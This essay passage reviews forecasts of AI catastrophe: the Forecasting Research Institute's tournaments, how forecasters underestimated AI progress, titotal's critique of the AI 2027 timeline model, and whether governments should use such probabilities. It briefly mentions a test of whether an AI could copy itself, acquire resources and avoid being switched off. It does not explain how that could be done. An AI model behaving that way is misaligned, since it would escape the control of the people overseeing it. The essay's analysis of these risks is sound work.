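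The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged over four months of discussion.

Neither group is clearly more trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions. The AI experts knew more about the technology, but some had probably chosen their field because they were already worried about AI.

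### Twenty-two people look for a crux

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much during the project. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement can't be due mainly to ignorance of the other side's arguments, because if it were, so much exposure to them would have changed more minds.

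The participants also looked for cruxes, which were questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100 as much as possible. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Their answers implied that settling this question would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

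Part of the reason is mathematical. People who reason consistently can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have moved. Suppose a worried person and a sceptic both think there is a 40% chance that an AI system will pass a test of some dangerous ability. Averaged over the two possible results, neither person's view changes, so the gap between them doesn't either. They can expect a question to narrow the gap only if they disagree about the likely answer. Two people who expect much the same events before 2030 will therefore struggle to find a useful crux, however much they disagree about 2100.

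Even a good crux needs an exact definition. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether "avoiding deactivation" meant that other copies would start up when one was switched off, or that the system could break into secure private computers and run there. The reader thought the second was much harder, at least for a large model designed for specialised hardware. If the two sides had read the question differently, its answer might not have helped resolve their disagreement.

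The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because "severe harm" included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. But some of the sceptics evidently had more doubt about how soon the danger would arrive than about whether it was real. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents the project as exploring how much this kind of collaboration can achieve. It seems to clarify disagreements without resolving them.

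### The first grades

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored everyone on them and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. But both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The next table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

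| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent. They aren't, because one surprise, the speed of AI progress, probably explains all of them. The evidence is closer to that from a single question, which favors the experts by perhaps three or four to one.

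The group with the higher estimates of catastrophe was more accurate about AI, but no more accurate about everything else. This comparison can't show whether the more accurate people within each group were also more worried. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to use the questions about 2030 to find out whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about long-term risk.

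### Eighteen months of surprises

Most forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who assumed that the leaders' predictions for the next six months would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

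The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Benjamin Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32% on the difficult FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts, but models reached 94% by September.

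Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If one improvement raises a score from 2% to 4%, a later improvement of the same size may raise it from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent forecasting errors. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted how well AI would write software by the end of the year. She used METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate, and she expected this to reach 24 hours by December. By early March a new model was already estimated at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range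 of 5 to 66 hours, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too cautious (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

"Almost everyone" is still a slight exaggeration. In one survey, people expected AI to reach 88% on a well-known coding test by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by the autumn of 2026, as Todd acknowledges. The errors Todd found come from one 18-month period in which one trend moved faster than expected, so they don't show that people always underestimate AI.

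### Progress and the later steps

In Todd's review, as on the tournament's AI questions, superforecasters were less worried than the experts and also less accurate. Test scores measure only what AI can do, so the worried experts' greater accuracy doesn't show that they are right about catastrophe too. Nobody has graded forecasts of Carlsmith's later premises, which are about what AI systems will try to do, whether people will stop them, and whether a loss of control would be permanent.

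Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving only a 25% chance that sufficiently capable AI would exist by 2100, and now treats its arrival as certain. If nothing else changes, the estimate rises fourfold to about 1.5%, half the AI experts' figure. The same correction would raise the sceptics' estimate in the follow-up study from 0.12% to 0.48%, still far below the worried group's 20%, so most of that gap must come from the later steps of the argument.

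Being wrong about capabilities is still some evidence that a forecaster is wrong about the later steps. A person may have underestimated AI because they expect the world to change slowly, and the same expectation would make them doubt that anything could permanently disempower humanity. Faster progress also leaves less time to solve alignment. Both are reasons for sceptics to raise their estimates of the risk somewhat further. But the experts may have predicted test scores better only because they work on AI, which gives them no special insight into how governments will respond to a disaster.

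Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI tests. But someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is a long way off, because they don't think the tests measure what matters.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Some of the best-known forecasts come from a computer model, whose assumptions are much easier to inspect than those of a verbal argument. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Everybody dies in one of its two endings. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had given Carlsmith's conclusion probabilities of 65% and 30%, respectively, in their reviews. Almost a million people visited the website in the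 first few weeks.

*AI 2027* combines many specific claims, so it is very unlikely to be right about all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland also had median dates later than 2027 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that when the story came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

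The authors supported the story with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to replace an AI company's best programmers and work about 30 times faster. The physicist who writes as titotal examined its equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The simpler version of the model starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The authors gave a probability of about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

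4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the time horizon is infinite by then. The next table shows how this changes the forecast before the model adds any other effects, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. The two forecasters had chosen thresholds of 1.5 months and 10 years for a superhuman coder.

| Time horizon at the start | Time horizon needed | Months at a constant doubling time | Months on the superexponential curve |
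|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

With the superexponential curve, the model's forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today or how capable it needs to become. A Reddit user had noticed this after setting the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds, which still gave the middle of 2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder. titotal accepts that such a curve might be a fair approximation for a short period, but found little reason to choose this one. Another curve, with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's 11 data points just as well and predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030, whereas a fitted version of the superexponential curve predicted an infinite one.

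Another fault was that the curve the authors called "exponential" grew faster than exponentially, because the model added the effect of AI helping with research. Running that part of the model backwards implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the authors had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by 3% to 30%. The authors said their preferred version fitted a curve to scores on a research test, but its code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen. A graph the authors had shared widely didn't come from the model.

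Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped an argument that titotal had shown to point the other way, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. They also defended using judgment where data is missing and called their model the least bad one available. The post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* supports them on one point, arguing that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

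titotal's criticism of the model seems right to me­thodologically minded readers on both sides, and Lifland conceded a good deal of it. He wrote that he had tried not to adjust the model's numbers to suit his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. When people choose both the curve and its settings by intuition, running a simulation thousands of times mostly returns the intuition. The advantage over a verbal argument is that a stranger could find out exactly where the intuition went in.

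### Later, then earlier

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, mainly because of corrections to the modelling rather than new evidence. About two years of the change came from changes to how the team modelled AI's effect on research. The previous model had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and a bug made it exaggerate how much AI would help before coding was fully automated.

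During 2026 the dates moved back again. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

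In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to faster coding progress than they had expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the original story. By August the estimate was 70% to 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

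Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's November report on Anthropic to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%. They all now expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That milestone is harder to reach than the one in the table.

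The original model was therefore badly flawed, but its dates may turn out to be closer than those of its more careful replacement. That would not vindicate the superexponential curve, just as the truth of the Unbalanced Group Theorem did not vindicate John Walter's proof. Which dates are closer is still uncertain, because the November forecast was a quick response to one estimate, and METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

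Lifland had tried to allow for mistakes in his models, much as Ord and colleagues recommend. In April 2025 one version of the model gave a median of December 2028 for superhuman coders, and he chose 2030. That December his new model gave late 2030 for automated coding, and he chose mid-2032. By his own forecast of November 2026, both adjustments went the wrong way. Knowing that an argument may be flawed is a reason to be less certain of its answer, but it doesn't show which way the answer is wrong.

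### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe deserve no weight in government decisions. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe how a forecaster might justify such an estimate. Insurers use records of many similar cases, but no past cases closely resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid because they understand how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess with a number attached. They argue that a government needs better reasons than this to restrict what people may do, because it has to justify the restriction to those who disagree.

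They also point out that nobody can measure how good a forecaster is at judging very rare events. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI won't cause extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 97%. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be there to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. It would take more than 110 independent questions with the same two forecasts and no disaster to favor them by 20 to 1.

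Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers are unreliable, and the changes in the AI 2027 forecasts support them. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide what to do, and its decision implies an assumption about the probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by a tenth of its current level. Even if we value the loss from such a catastrophe at only $10 trillion, which is surely too low, the rule is worth its cost if the current chance is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as though the chance were lower.

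On this reply, the $1 billion rule is worthwhile at both 0.12% and 20%, so no one has to choose between the two estimates. A rule with the same effect that cost $100 billion would be worthwhile only above 10%, so the decision would depend on which group's estimate one accepted. The calculation also assumes that the rule works, and estimates of what a new law would achieve may be as unreliable as estimates of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever the probability is, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Someone who accepts the reply can support many of the same measures, since they are worth paying for across most of the range over which forecasters disagree.
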